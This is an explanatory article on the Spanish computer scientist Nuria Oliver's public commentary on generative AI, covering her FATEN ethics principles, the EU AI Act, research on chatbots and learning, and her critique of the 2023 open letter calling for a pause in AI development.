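# Nuria Oliver's public commentary on generative AI and AI regulation in Spain and Europe

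## Who Nuria Oliver is and what she means by human-centric AI

Nuria Oliver is a Spanish computer scientist who directs ELLIS Alicante, a research foundation devoted to the ethics and social uses of artificial intelligence (AI). She often comments on AI in the Spanish and European press. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, she has written and spoken about how such systems affect human skills, the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, and how Spain and the European Union should regulate the technology. Over the same period, she has sat on several public bodies that deal with AI, so she sometimes comments on rules she helped to draft or on an agency she helped to oversee.

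### Career

Oliver finished her doctorate at the MIT Media Lab in 2000, with a thesis on statistical models of how people behave, alone and with one another. Much of her work in industry kept to that subject. At Microsoft Research, until 2007, she worked on the interfaces between people and computers. At the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, where she stayed until 2016, she used the mobile phone as a sensor of human activity; in one study she and her colleagues inferred from phone use when the owner was bored. In 2017 she moved to Vodafone to direct its research in data science. The author's note in Barcelona Metròpolis, a magazine of the city of Barcelona, listed her as chief scientific adviser to the Vodafone Institute in July 2023, a role she kept until 2024. She spent about two decades building models of human behaviour, which bears on her frequent warnings that companies can model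 people's tastes and weaknesses and use the models to steer them.

In 2020 the Valencian regional government made Oliver its commissioner for AI and COVID-19. She led its data science team until March 2022 and launched a public survey on the pandemic's effects that drew more than 700,000 participants.

By then she had already won Alicante a place in ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of AI research centres that she co-founded and serves as vice-president. According to ELLIS Alicante's *2025 Annual Report*, the Alicante foundation is the only unit in the network that works exclusively on ethical, responsible and human-centred AI. It published 29 scientific papers in 2025. Companies, donors and public bodies fund it, above all the Valencian government, which had committed 1.5 million euros a year but set aside 380,000 in its 2025 budget. The foundation's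 research overlaps with the themes of Oliver's press articles. ELLIS Alicante's *2024 Annual Report* covers work on beauty filters, chatbots that question students instead of answering them, and fair credit models.

### Public posts on AI

Oliver has been a member and spokesperson of a high-level committee that advises the Spanish government on AI and big data. In December 2023, the Spanish trade outlet ESMARTCITY (2023) reported that she was on the first board of AESIA, Spain's agency for the supervision of AI. Officials fill every seat except one, which the statutes reserve for an expert who represents the AI field. Two advisory bodies, one on AI and one on digitalisation, chose Oliver for that seat.

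In February 2024, de Miguel (2024), head of operations at Oliver's foundation, announced in *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* that Oliver would represent Spain on the panel, which advises the writers of an international report on AI safety. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs that report. Later that year, the EU picked Oliver to chair the working group on transparency for its Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

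It is not clear whether she still holds all of these posts in late 2026. Fundación Banco Sabadell's *Currículum Nuria Oliver*, a CV from 2025, lists her as AESIA's only independent board member, but her seat is unconfirmed after that. La Moncloa's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026), the government's April list of advisers to the agency's new Ideas Lab, does not include her. That committee is separate from the board, so her absence is no evidence that she left the board. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her as an author, alongside other countries' nominees.

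| Post | Dates | What the body does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish government's high-level advisory committee on AI and big data: member and spokesperson | Start date unconfirmed | Advises the government on AI and data policy | Unconfirmed; not in the 2025 CV from Fundación Banco Sabadell |
| AESIA board: independent expert | From December 2023 | Oversees the agency, approves its draft budget and accounts, appoints and dismisses its director | In post in 2025; unconfirmed since |
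| International AI Safety Report, expert panel: representative of Spain | From February 2024 | Gives feedback on a survey of the scientific evidence about general-purpose AI and its risks | Among the contributors in February 2026; unconfirmed since |
| EU Code of Practice, transparency group: chair | 2024 to July 2025 | Drafted the code's part on transparency | Drafting ended with the code's publication |

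### The FATEN principles

Oliver uses "human-centric AI" to mean AI designed around human needs, to complement people and not replace them. The idea rests on a distinction between technical development and progress. In *Inteligencia artificial y derechos digitales*, an essay for the magazine of Telefónica's foundation, Oliver (2025) argues that a system may run a warehouse more efficiently and still not count as progress if it depends on excessive surveillance, worse jobs and vast amounts of water and electricity. She would judge AI by its effect on society, not by how impressive its performance is. She also asks whether a task needs AI at all, since a simpler tool is often cheaper and easier to understand.

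She explained this in detail in *Ethical, responsible artificial intelligence for the common good* (2023), an essay in Barcelona Metròpolis. By then, governments, professional bodies and international organisations had published dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI. Oliver groups most of these principles under the acronym FATEN, in which several letters stand for more than one thing. She presents it as an extension of the four principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice).

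She mentions lending only in passing, as a field with known cases of discrimination, but it is a good example of what the letters require. Suppose a bank trains a system on its past loans, each marked as repaid or not. The system estimates each new applicant's probability of default, and the bank rejects anyone above a certain threshold.

F is for fairness, by which Oliver means the absence of discrimination. She traces discrimination to biased training data, a poor choice of algorithm or model, and biased interpretation of the results. If the bank's staff used to refuse people from a certain district, its records contain few repaid loans from there and don't show which refused applicants would have repaid. A model that uses postcodes may then repeat the old pattern. A loan officer may also interpret the same middling score differently for two applicants, refusing one and asking the other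 for more documents. On credit, Oliver cites a 2021 paper by the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, who found that credit scores predict default less accurately for disadvantaged groups in the United States, mainly because their credit files contain less information.

The A stands for autonomy, accountability and augmentation. Autonomy means that people choose their own thoughts and actions, so the bank may not use a model of a customer's moods to offer an expensive loan at a weak moment. Accountability means that an identifiable person has to answer for a wrongly refused loan. Augmentation means that a loan officer makes the decision with the help of the score.

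T stands for trust, which for Oliver requires competence, reliability (competence that lasts), and honesty and transparency. A score that worked in good years but fails in a recession meets the first condition but not the second. She calls a system transparent when non-experts can easily observe and understand it, a demanding standard for a bank whose model combines hundreds of variables. In the 2025 essay she adds that a system can be opaque because a company hides its method to protect its property, because users lack the knowledge to follow it, or because the method itself is too complex, as in deep learning. The bank could fix the first problem by publishing its method and the second by explaining it, but the third might require a simpler model.

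The letter E covers concerns beyond the individual applicant. It stands first for "bEneficence", capitalised to fit the acronym, which means maximising good effects, with attention to sustainability, diversity and truthfulness. A bank would have to show that its system brings credit to deserving people who did not get it before, and that a small gain in accuracy is worth the computing power. E also stands for equity, which Oliver applies to market power. A few American and Chinese companies hold much of the valuable data on human behaviour, and she wants new models for owning, managing and regulating it. In 2025 she added a third meaning, education, for everyone from schoolchildren to politicians.

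N stands for non-maleficence, or minimizing harm. It covers prudence, security, privacy and reproducibility, and requires developers to evaluate a model thoroughly before deploying it. The bank would first test its system on old applications, check that the same application always gets the same score, and protect the files.

FATEN works better as a checklist than as a way to settle conflicts, because Oliver does not rank the principles or say how much of each is enough. Fairness alone has several mathematical definitions, which can conflict. If two groups of loan applicants default at different rates, a credit score cannot, except in special cases, both mean the same probability of default in each group and produce the same error rates in each. Fairness can also conflict with privacy. A bank needs to know its applicants' ethnicity to check whether it treats ethnic groups equally, and the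 computer scientists Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri showed in 2021 that training a model to be fair can make it leak more about the disadvantaged people in its data. The reading group at Oliver's institute discussed their paper in January 2025.

She looks for enforcement from outside the company that builds the system. The 2023 essay mentions external ethics committees, advisers with oversight powers, and data stewards, who are responsible for the quality and governance of an organisation's data. It also mentions, as an alternative, laws that require open processes or compliance with ethical principles.

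### The AI Act and the vocabulary of the debate

The European Union has such a law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its requirements are stricter for riskier uses. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. Judging whether a person is creditworthy counts as a high-risk use, so a company that supplies a loan algorithm has to manage its risks, check the training data, keep records and design the system so that a human can oversee it. A lighter tier requires disclosure. People must be told that they are talking to a machine, and certain artificial images, sounds and videos need a label. Most other uses, such as spam filters, have no new requirements.

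Generative AI fits this scheme badly. These systems learn statistical patterns from enormous collections of material and use them to produce new text, images, audio, video or code. A chatbot, for example, builds its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. The same model can draft a love letter or assess a loan application, so its maker cannot assign it to one tier in advance. Legislators therefore wrote separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers must document these models, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy on copyright, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more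 than 10^25 calculations.

Oliver's own description of the technology is hard to reconcile with this category. In the 2025 essay she wrote that present systems excel at specific tasks, such as playing chess, translating or generating plausible text, and that each can do only its own task. That is true of a chess program, but it is true of the models behind ChatGPT only if everything they do with language counts as a single task. She also helped to draft the code for rules that exist because one model can do so many things.

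Two more terms from philosophy matter for Oliver's disagreement with the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the chance of a good future. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify even if everyone survived it. In the AI version, people build systems more capable than themselves and then cannot correct or stop them. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters reason that future people may vastly outnumber those alive today, so even a small cut in the risk of extinction could outweigh large benefits now. People can fear extinction without being longtermists, since it would also kill everyone now living.

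### The public record

Oliver comments often in public, but she writes few articles. For 2025, ELLIS Alicante counted more than 130 media appearances and two articles for the Alicante newspaper Información. For 2024, it counted more than 90 appearances and three articles, for El País and for Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs. The Madrid daily ABC has also published her. The totals are a better measure of the institute's visibility than of how much Oliver has said, because they cover the whole foundation, whose younger researchers also speak in public. ELLIS Alicante also doesn't explain how it counts, so one interview that several outlets reprinted may count several times.

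A signed article is the best evidence of her views, because she chose the argument and is responsible for the wording, though not always the headline. But she reuses her material. Large parts of the 2025 essay, including the conditions of trust and the passage on the power of technology companies, closely follow the 2023 one. This repetition is good evidence that she still holds a view, but weaker evidence that she has tested it against newer systems.

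Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Nuria Oliver* (2024) is an interview that the city council reproduced from Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, after awarding her a science prize. The headline, that AI will be part of the answer to this century's challenges but not the whole of it, is hers in substance, though an editor chose it. In an interview, someone else picks the questions and edits the answers. Interviews are most useful where she answers something she would not have raised herself, and her direct quotations are better evidence of her views than a reporter's paraphrase.

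Press releases are good sources for names and dates. De Miguel's announcement establishes when Oliver joined the safety panel and in what role, but the phrase "landmark report" is the foundation's publicity, not Oliver's judgement. Joint documents need similar care. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), presenting the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote that 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a panel member, and that more than 100 experts contributed. With so many contributors, Oliver's name on the report is evidence that she took part, but no sentence in it can be treated as her personal opinion.

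## What she says ChatGPT and similar systems do to writing, thinking and education

In *The future is not written, will an algorithm write it?*, Oliver (2023) imagines a society in which people have stopped writing. The newspaper ABC published the article on 14 April 2023, four and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

### The argument about lost skills

Oliver compares generative AI to Gutenberg's press, which came more than 5,000 years after the invention of writing, and to the web, which let almost anyone publish. The difference, she says, is that until now a human wrote every text. In her view, large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, handle dozens of languages at least as well as people do and much faster, and readers cannot tell their text from a person's. Until recently, she writes, it was science fiction that a machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge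 chats with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

"Science tells us that we are lazy by nature," Oliver writes, so if a program can do something for us, we will let it. She adds that in nature, whatever is not used tends to disappear. She concludes that a society without writing is hard to imagine but plausible.

Oliver grants that the technology has large benefits. Within weeks of its release, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT to produce summaries, recipes, poems and computer code in any style, which she calls a massive democratization of access to information. It also spares people the fear of the blank page. She weighs these benefits against the energy the systems consume and the quality of their writing, which may be false and may repeat or worsen the prejudices in the training texts. Billions of such texts could soon exist alongside those written by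 people.

Oliver would miss the blank page most. She describes the satisfaction of seeing an idea that existed only in one's mind take shape, and hopes that blank pages will keep making people think.

She cites no study for either premise, and the one about disuse is weaker. Cave fish lost their eyes over many generations, and a person who stops speaking French gets rusty within years. But every child learns to write from scratch, so a society would lose writing only if schools stopped teaching it or adults stopped needing it. She also says that people write to understand one another, to heal and to remember, which counts against her conclusion because a chatbot's text is a poor substitute for that. People still play chess, although computers beat them. Her argument works better for writing people have to do, such as school essays and office reports, which is where many of them get most of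 their practice.

### Children, jobs and disinformation

Oliver appeared on the Plaza podcast in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. ELLIS Alicante's *Interview with Nuria Oliver* (2022), a short notice of the episode, is mostly about algorithms that quietly make decisions affecting people; writing was not yet the main theme. The podcast had also "interviewed" ChatGPT using speech software. The notice includes a remark that general AI, able to emulate a human being, still seems far away, but it does not attribute this to Oliver.

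On 28 April 2023, she opened a debate on AI and critical thinking at Fundación Banco Santander, the bank's foundation. The foundation's written account, *Inteligencia Artificial & pensamiento crítico*, merges her talk with the remarks of the guests, who included an economist, a former justice minister and a spokesman for the conservative Partido Popular. It attributes only one sentence to her by name, which says that society is not prepared to understand the challenges it faces or to contribute. A passage on three kinds of opacity is probably also hers, because it matches her 2025 essay for Telefónica's foundation. The complaint that Europe lags behind the United States and China may equally be from the economist, Andrés Pedreño, whose book on the subject the account recommends.

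Despite the debate's title, the account has little on how chatbots affect thinking and more on young people. It cites a Unicef report that one in three Spanish adolescents uses social media in a problematic way, and recommends training in computational thinking, which includes algorithms, programming, data, networks and hardware.

Oliver took up both points under her own name a month later. Her El País interview of 22 May 2023 had a headline that ELLIS Alicante (2023) translated as *We accept addictive technology and we give it to our children*, which implies that adults are to blame as well as companies. She proposes teaching computational thinking across the primary curriculum, without computers. A class might, for example, sort cards by following written rules, find the rule that gives the wrong order and correct it. Children would learn how a program works without spending more time on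 a screen. It is less certain that this would protect them from addictive apps, because people can understand how an addictive product works and still be addicted to it.

She thinks adults are vulnerable too. In *AI will not be the solution to the challenges* (2024), Barcelona City Council's reprint of her interview with Academia Europaea, she says that models of people's desires, needs and personality, like those she has built, can influence their decisions subliminally. She points to recent elections in the United States and Britain, but does not name a campaign or give evidence that such models changed anyone's vote. She also wants people to know whether they are dealing with a chatbot or a human.

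In this interview, a year before the Telefónica essay, she already includes education in her FATEN principles, and she singles out professionals whose work technology is transforming. She says little else there about jobs. She is happy for AI to take over billing and scheduling in hospitals so that staff have more time for patients, and she mentions chatbots that answer simple medical questions. So she objects to handing work to machines only when people need to do that work themselves. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a doctor who saves time by no longer writing up her own notes but may think less about the patient as a result.

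In the same interview, Oliver mentions robotic pets as a way to reduce loneliness among older people. Her institute has since begun to study the risks of artificial companions, in a doctoral project that started in November 2025. The project covers mental health and the psychological effects of depending on chatbots or using them constantly. It had no publications by the end of 2025.

In 2023 Oliver warned that machine-written text might not be true. In her letter for the 2025 annual report of ELLIS Alicante, she describes a year marked by the spread of disinformation and the use of AI in conflicts. She also names chatbots that foster critical thinking as one of the institute's areas of progress.

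### Evidence on whether skills fade

Oliver's premise about laziness has some support. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz et al., 2025), a position paper that Oliver co-wrote, cites an experiment in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. If people mistake effort for failure, they will tend to prefer a tool that removes the effort. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz et al., 2026) cites research in which professionals often handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing.

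The evidence that abilities then decline is more mixed. The 2025 position paper warns of "cognitive atrophy" and relies partly on a study by Michael Gerlich from the same year. Gerlich studied 666 people in Britain and found that those who relied more on AI tended to score lower on critical thinking. He linked the two statistically through cognitive offloading, the use of an external tool to save mental effort. But he did not follow people over time, so weaker thinkers may also turn to AI more.

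A better test would compare people who have lost access to a chatbot with people who never had one. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues did this in a study published in 2025, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a standard chatbot built on GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and the third had no AI. During practice, the standard chatbot raised scores by 48 percent and the hints version by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the group that had practised without AI, and students who had received hints scored about the same as that group.

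This evidence is the best support for Oliver's fear, though it covers only one subject and a few lessons. It also concerns students who failed to learn new material, which is different from adults losing an ability they already have.

Another 2025 experiment, by Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, found that using AI does not always reduce learning. It compared an AI tutor with active teaching in class. Each of the 194 physics students took one lesson with the tutor and one in class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had built the tutor around established teaching methods and tested the students soon after each lesson, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots or long-term memory.

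Students tend to share Oliver's worry. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), which Oliver co-wrote, analyses 49 essays on whether AI changes what it means to learn, drafted without AI by students at three schools in German-speaking Switzerland, with a median age of 17. The students connected reliance on AI with less thinking in 39 of the essays, or 80 percent, and described AI that deepens thinking in eight. The essays show what students believe, in response to a question that invited such views, and do not measure their ability. The paper also proposes a vicious circle in which students who make less effort trust the machine too much, lose confidence and independence, and then rely on it more. The researchers describe the last link as weakly supported.

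Together, these studies support the claim that students who let a chatbot supply the answers may learn less of what they are practising, and that the chatbot's design matters a great deal. None of them shows a population losing the ability to write, so this claim is narrower than the one in ABC.

### Chatbots that ask questions

Oliver proposes a chatbot that makes people do the thinking. Her group's motto is "scaffold, do not substitute". In teaching, scaffolding is help that the teacher withdraws as the learner improves.

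An early step was a competition held with the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language technology. Thirteen teams built systems to read a passage from a political debate and write three critical questions about it. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) defines these as questions that help a reader judge whether to accept an argument. If a politician says a tax cut will work because a famous physicist supports it, a critical question would be whether the physicist knows about taxes.

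*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. ELLIS Alicante's *IA para el pensamiento crítico* (2025) credits the entry to a team that Lucile Favero led under Oliver's supervision. The entry uses two language models. The first, the Questioner, writes eight questions. For four of them, its instructions include the passage's argument types, such as an appeal to an expert, with example questions for each type. The second, the Judge, picks the best three.

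Writing good questions proved easier than recognising them. In one of the team's tests, the Judge chose a useful question 59.3 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for a random choice from the same eight questions. A perfect judge would have reached 93.5 percent.

For the final, on 34 new passages, a program compared each question with ones that people had already labelled, and human evaluators assessed those without a close match. The best entry scored 67.6, so about two thirds of its questions were useful. The team had submitted three versions, one of which used only small open models that can run on a student's laptop, which would keep pupils' data private. The other two used OpenAI's GPT-4o for one or both roles. On the automatic score alone, the version with GPT-4o in both roles got 50.0 and the version with only small models got 36.3, so the victory is weak evidence that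 models that run on a laptop are good enough. The competition did not measure whether the questions improve anyone's thinking.

Her group tested the idea in classrooms in June and July 2026. *Thinking Is Not Writing* reports a trial of MAIKE, a chatbot that looks for weak points in a pupil's essay and asks about them. If a pupil writes that a right answer proves learning, MAIKE might ask how it proves that. The pupil works out the idea in "Think" mode and plans how to change the essay in "Write" mode. The researchers instruct MAIKE never to supply the argument or the wording.

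Favero and colleagues randomly assigned 65 pupils at four Swiss schools to MAIKE or to a simpler chatbot that used the same language model and was also barred from writing the essay. The researchers excluded three pupils who spent most of the session off topic, trying to hack the chatbot or asking it to do the work. Among the rest, 12 of 30 pupils improved their essays with MAIKE, and 13 of 32 did with the other chatbot. No essays got worse overall with MAIKE, while three did with the other chatbot. But only five MAIKE pupils improved the logic of their essays, compared with 11 in the other group.

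The conversations differed more than the essays. Pupils discussed the ideas in their essays in 56 percent of their messages to MAIKE and 44 percent of those to the other chatbot. A related pupil-by-pupil comparison was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. In the MAIKE group, pupils who more often made a real change to the text after discussing ideas also tended to improve more, a pattern absent from the other group. This was one of 13 relationships the researchers examined, so it could be a chance finding. The marking was also imprecise. Two teachers scored the essays on five qualities, and the researchers dropped two of these because the teachers agreed on them no more often than chance.

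Every pupil in the trial had a chatbot, and none later wrote an essay without one, so the trial cannot show whether MAIKE protects the skills that Oliver fears people will lose. ELLIS Alicante's published plan for the project comes closer to testing this, because it compares MAIKE with standard chatbots and traditional teaching and measures how much knowledge pupils retain.

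## The 2023 call to pause AI and her case for putting present harms first

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale dangers. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Oliver replied in El País on 3 May with *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She agreed that AI urgently needs governance and regulation, but called the institute's motives and its focus on existential risk "highly controversial and questionable".

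### What the letter asked for

The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every major developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Other AI research could continue.

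During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outsiders would audit the laboratories against them. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers speed up regulation. The institute wanted new authorities for AI, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic content, an auditing and certification system, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption.

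The institute based its case on four questions: whether to let machines fill the media with propaganda and falsehoods, whether to hand them every job, even the satisfying ones, whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day replace humanity, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

### The threshold and the six months

Oliver asks what "more powerful than GPT-4" can mean when nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 can do. She was right about the secrecy, since OpenAI had not published the model's size or the computing power used to train it. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), dated 31 March, the institute had already proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power and setting a limit on it, though it gave no figure. The vagueness was a real fault, but a second draft could have fixed it, because a regulator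 can choose a figure without knowing GPT-4's, as EU legislators later did in the AI Act.

A better objection to the threshold, which Oliver did not make, is that a limit on large training runs would miss some of the progress in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training and from using more computing power when a model answers.

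She also thought six months absurdly short, given that Europe had been working on the AI Act for over two years. The Act took another 15 months to enter into force, which supports her. But the institute had asked only for safety protocols within the pause, and it conceded in the FAQ that a full governance system would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Her point could also be an argument for a longer pause, since six months is too little if good rules take three years and a new model takes a few months. Oliver doesn't consider this, and her article doesn't propose what laboratories should do while legislators work.

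### Her list of present harms

The article centres on nine problems that Oliver thinks should come first. She says they are "noticeably absent" from the letter. The table compares her whole list with the letter and with the institute's FAQ, which came out a month before her reply.

| Harm on Oliver's list | In the letter | In the FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of privacy, and mass use of data without explicit consent, possibly infringing the intellectual property of those who created it | Absent | Absent |
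| Exploitation of the workers who annotate data and train and correct AI systems, many of them in developing countries on meagre wages | Absent | Only a general mention of harm to labour |
| Bias and discrimination that perpetuate or worsen stereotypes and oppression | Absent | Named |
| Lack of transparency in the models and their uses | Research on transparency; outside audits | A hope that a pause would encourage it |
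| Carbon footprint of large neural networks | Absent | Environmental damage named |
| Subliminal manipulation of human behaviour | Only as propaganda | Only as misinformation |
| Generative systems that invent texts, images, audio and video with no basis in reality | "Untruth"; watermarks | Misinformation named |
| Fragility of large models, which make mistakes and which people can deceive | Research on accuracy and robustness | Only a general mention of unsafe products |
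| Concentration of power in a few companies and their billionaire owners or investors | Only in the line on "unelected tech leaders" | Concentration of economic power named |

Oliver is right about four of the nine and overstates her case on the other five. She also leaves out two things that the letter covers. One is job losses, despite her concern for the people who label data. The other is legal liability for the damage AI causes, which would give victims of several of the harms she lists a way to get compensation.

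Her complaint is stronger as a criticism of the proposed pause, because a halt to training larger models would not have changed any system already in use. A bank could have kept using a discriminatory credit model throughout the six months, and the institute said explicitly that the pause did not cover products on the market.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made a similar complaint within days of the letter, and Oliver mentions their reply approvingly. The letter's first footnote cites their paper on the dangers of "stochastic parrots", which dealt with the social and environmental harms of large language models. They argued that AI's harms are real, present and caused by people and companies. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

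The same footnote also includes a paper that links the two kinds of danger. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that the political and social effects of existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, a company with too much power over information, the ninth item on Oliver's list, is a present harm that could also leave a society less able to deal with a pandemic or a war. On that view, working on her list also reduces existential risk, and she could say so without accepting longtermism.

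### Longtermism and the institute's motives

Oliver writes that to understand the letter, readers need to know about longtermism, "which some consider a religion", and effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. She says longtermists see progress as creating trillions of digital post-humans who live in a vast computer simulation and colonise space with the help of an all-powerful, friendly AI.

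Oliver presents the most exotic version of longtermism as if it were the whole doctrine. Some people have written about that version, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated in a 2003 essay how many people, including simulated ones, the resources of nearby galaxies could support. But William MacAskill, who did much to popularise longtermism, defines it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as making the far future a key moral priority. That definition doesn't mention digital people, and anyone who worries about the climate in 2150 could accept it.

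She also says that longtermism justifies spending nothing on poverty or inequality unless they threaten humanity's future. Whether it does again depends on the version of longtermism. MacAskill's definition makes the future one priority among several. He and Hilary Greaves have also defended a stronger thesis, that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Someone with a fixed budget who accepts this would struggle to justify spending much on present poverty for its own sake, so her criticism has force against the stronger thesis.

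Spanish critics still link longtermism to the interests of technology companies. An essay in the magazine Letras Libres (2026) mocks the calculations of the philosopher Toby Ord, who ranks AI as the greatest existential risk. It describes tycoons who reject all regulation because, they say, only they know how to build a superintelligence that will save us. That description fits the Future of Life Institute poorly, since the institute was asking governments to step in.

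The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. A writer's motives matter when readers have to take the writer's word for a fact, or when the writer may have chosen only the convenient facts. They matter much less for a proposal that anyone can examine, so the institute's hopes for the distant future don't determine whether outside audits are a good idea.

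The signatures also show that people could support the letter for other reasons. Daron Acemoglu is an economist who studies jobs and inequality, Gary Marcus is a persistent critic of exaggerated claims about language models, and Tristan Harris campaigns against manipulative social media. The Chilean newspaper El Mercurio de Antofagasta (2023) also named Carles Sierra, who directed a public AI research institute in Spain, among the signatories. None of them is a prominent longtermist. Their support counts against Oliver's claim that readers need longtermism to make sense of the letter, but it does not disprove her account of the letter's origins, because they did not write it.

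### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

Oliver's most testable claim is that talk of existential risk "diverts attention" from what AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

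Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, everyone then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

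Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them.

One result, from the second experiment, was consistent with Oliver's argument. People who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the difference was just short of statistical significance, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. The drop in the second was probably due to chance, although a small effect is still possible.

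These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Oliver was also talking about money and institutions, since she wrote that longtermist ideas had reached governments. A minister who worries equally about bias and extinction may still have only one team of AI experts to assign. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes described the result cautiously in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

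Press coverage is closer to what Oliver had in mind, and García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) studied it for Spain in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*. They collected 2,705 articles published by six Spanish news outlets between December 2022 and November 2023, and found 547 statements that specified who or what was at risk. Risks to civilisation and humanity were the most common, at 27.7 percent, just ahead of risks to individuals, such as loss of privacy or of a job, at 26.5 percent. Only five statements (0.9 percent) were about risks to the environment, so Oliver had good reason to complain that people were ignoring AI's carbon footprint.

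In April 2023, just after the pause letter, the two leading categories were almost level, at 25 and 24 statements. In May, the month of Oliver's article, civilisation led by 31 to 17. García-Orosa and colleagues link the May figure to a short statement on extinction risk signed by AI scientists and company heads, but it came out on 30 May, too late to explain most of the month's coverage. Their method may also undercount present harms because they searched for the word "risk", which a report on a biased algorithm need not contain. The civilisation category is also broad and includes autonomous weapons and disinformation campaigns. The figures show that the press gave extreme scenarios a lot of space, but not that it would otherwise have given that space to Oliver's list.

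Critics also argue that talk of extinction feeds excitement and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, which in turn caused the fear. It accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current problems, but that objection is about lobbying and would apply whether or not anyone feared extinction.

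Some evidence suggests that talking about the present harms Oliver emphasises is also a better way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages were about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. They wrote that campaigns built on extinction had not mobilised the public for long. If they are right, warnings about extinction compete less with present harms for public attention than Oliver feared.

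### The race as a choice

Oliver writes that companies chose the "race for artificial intelligence" for profit and power, without society's collective agreement, and that institutions failed to react in time. She rejects what she calls "false technological determinism", the belief that technology follows a fixed course and people can only adapt. In an interview with the Chilean newspaper La Tercera, she called on citizens to mobilise against this belief and regretted that very few people feel able to use AI to solve their own problems or change society.

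Oliver is closer to the institute on this subject than her article suggests, because calling for a pause assumes that the race is not inevitable. The letter said that society had halted other technologies, such as human cloning, and the FAQ added the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had stopped certain experiments with DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Her criticism does fit one phrase in the letter, "give society a chance to adapt", because she wants technology to adapt to people instead.

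A company that chose to join the AI race may still find it hard to leave. It might prefer that everyone stop, yet continue because stopping alone would give a competitor the lead. The institute gave this as a reason for a joint pause. Regulation, which Oliver prefers, addresses the same problem by binding all the companies in a jurisdiction, though not those outside it. The voluntary approach failed, and The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that the letter had no impact on the industry's pace. Confident citizens with their own uses for AI would not have changed that either, unless they also put pressure on legislators.

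### The safety panel and the later call for a ban

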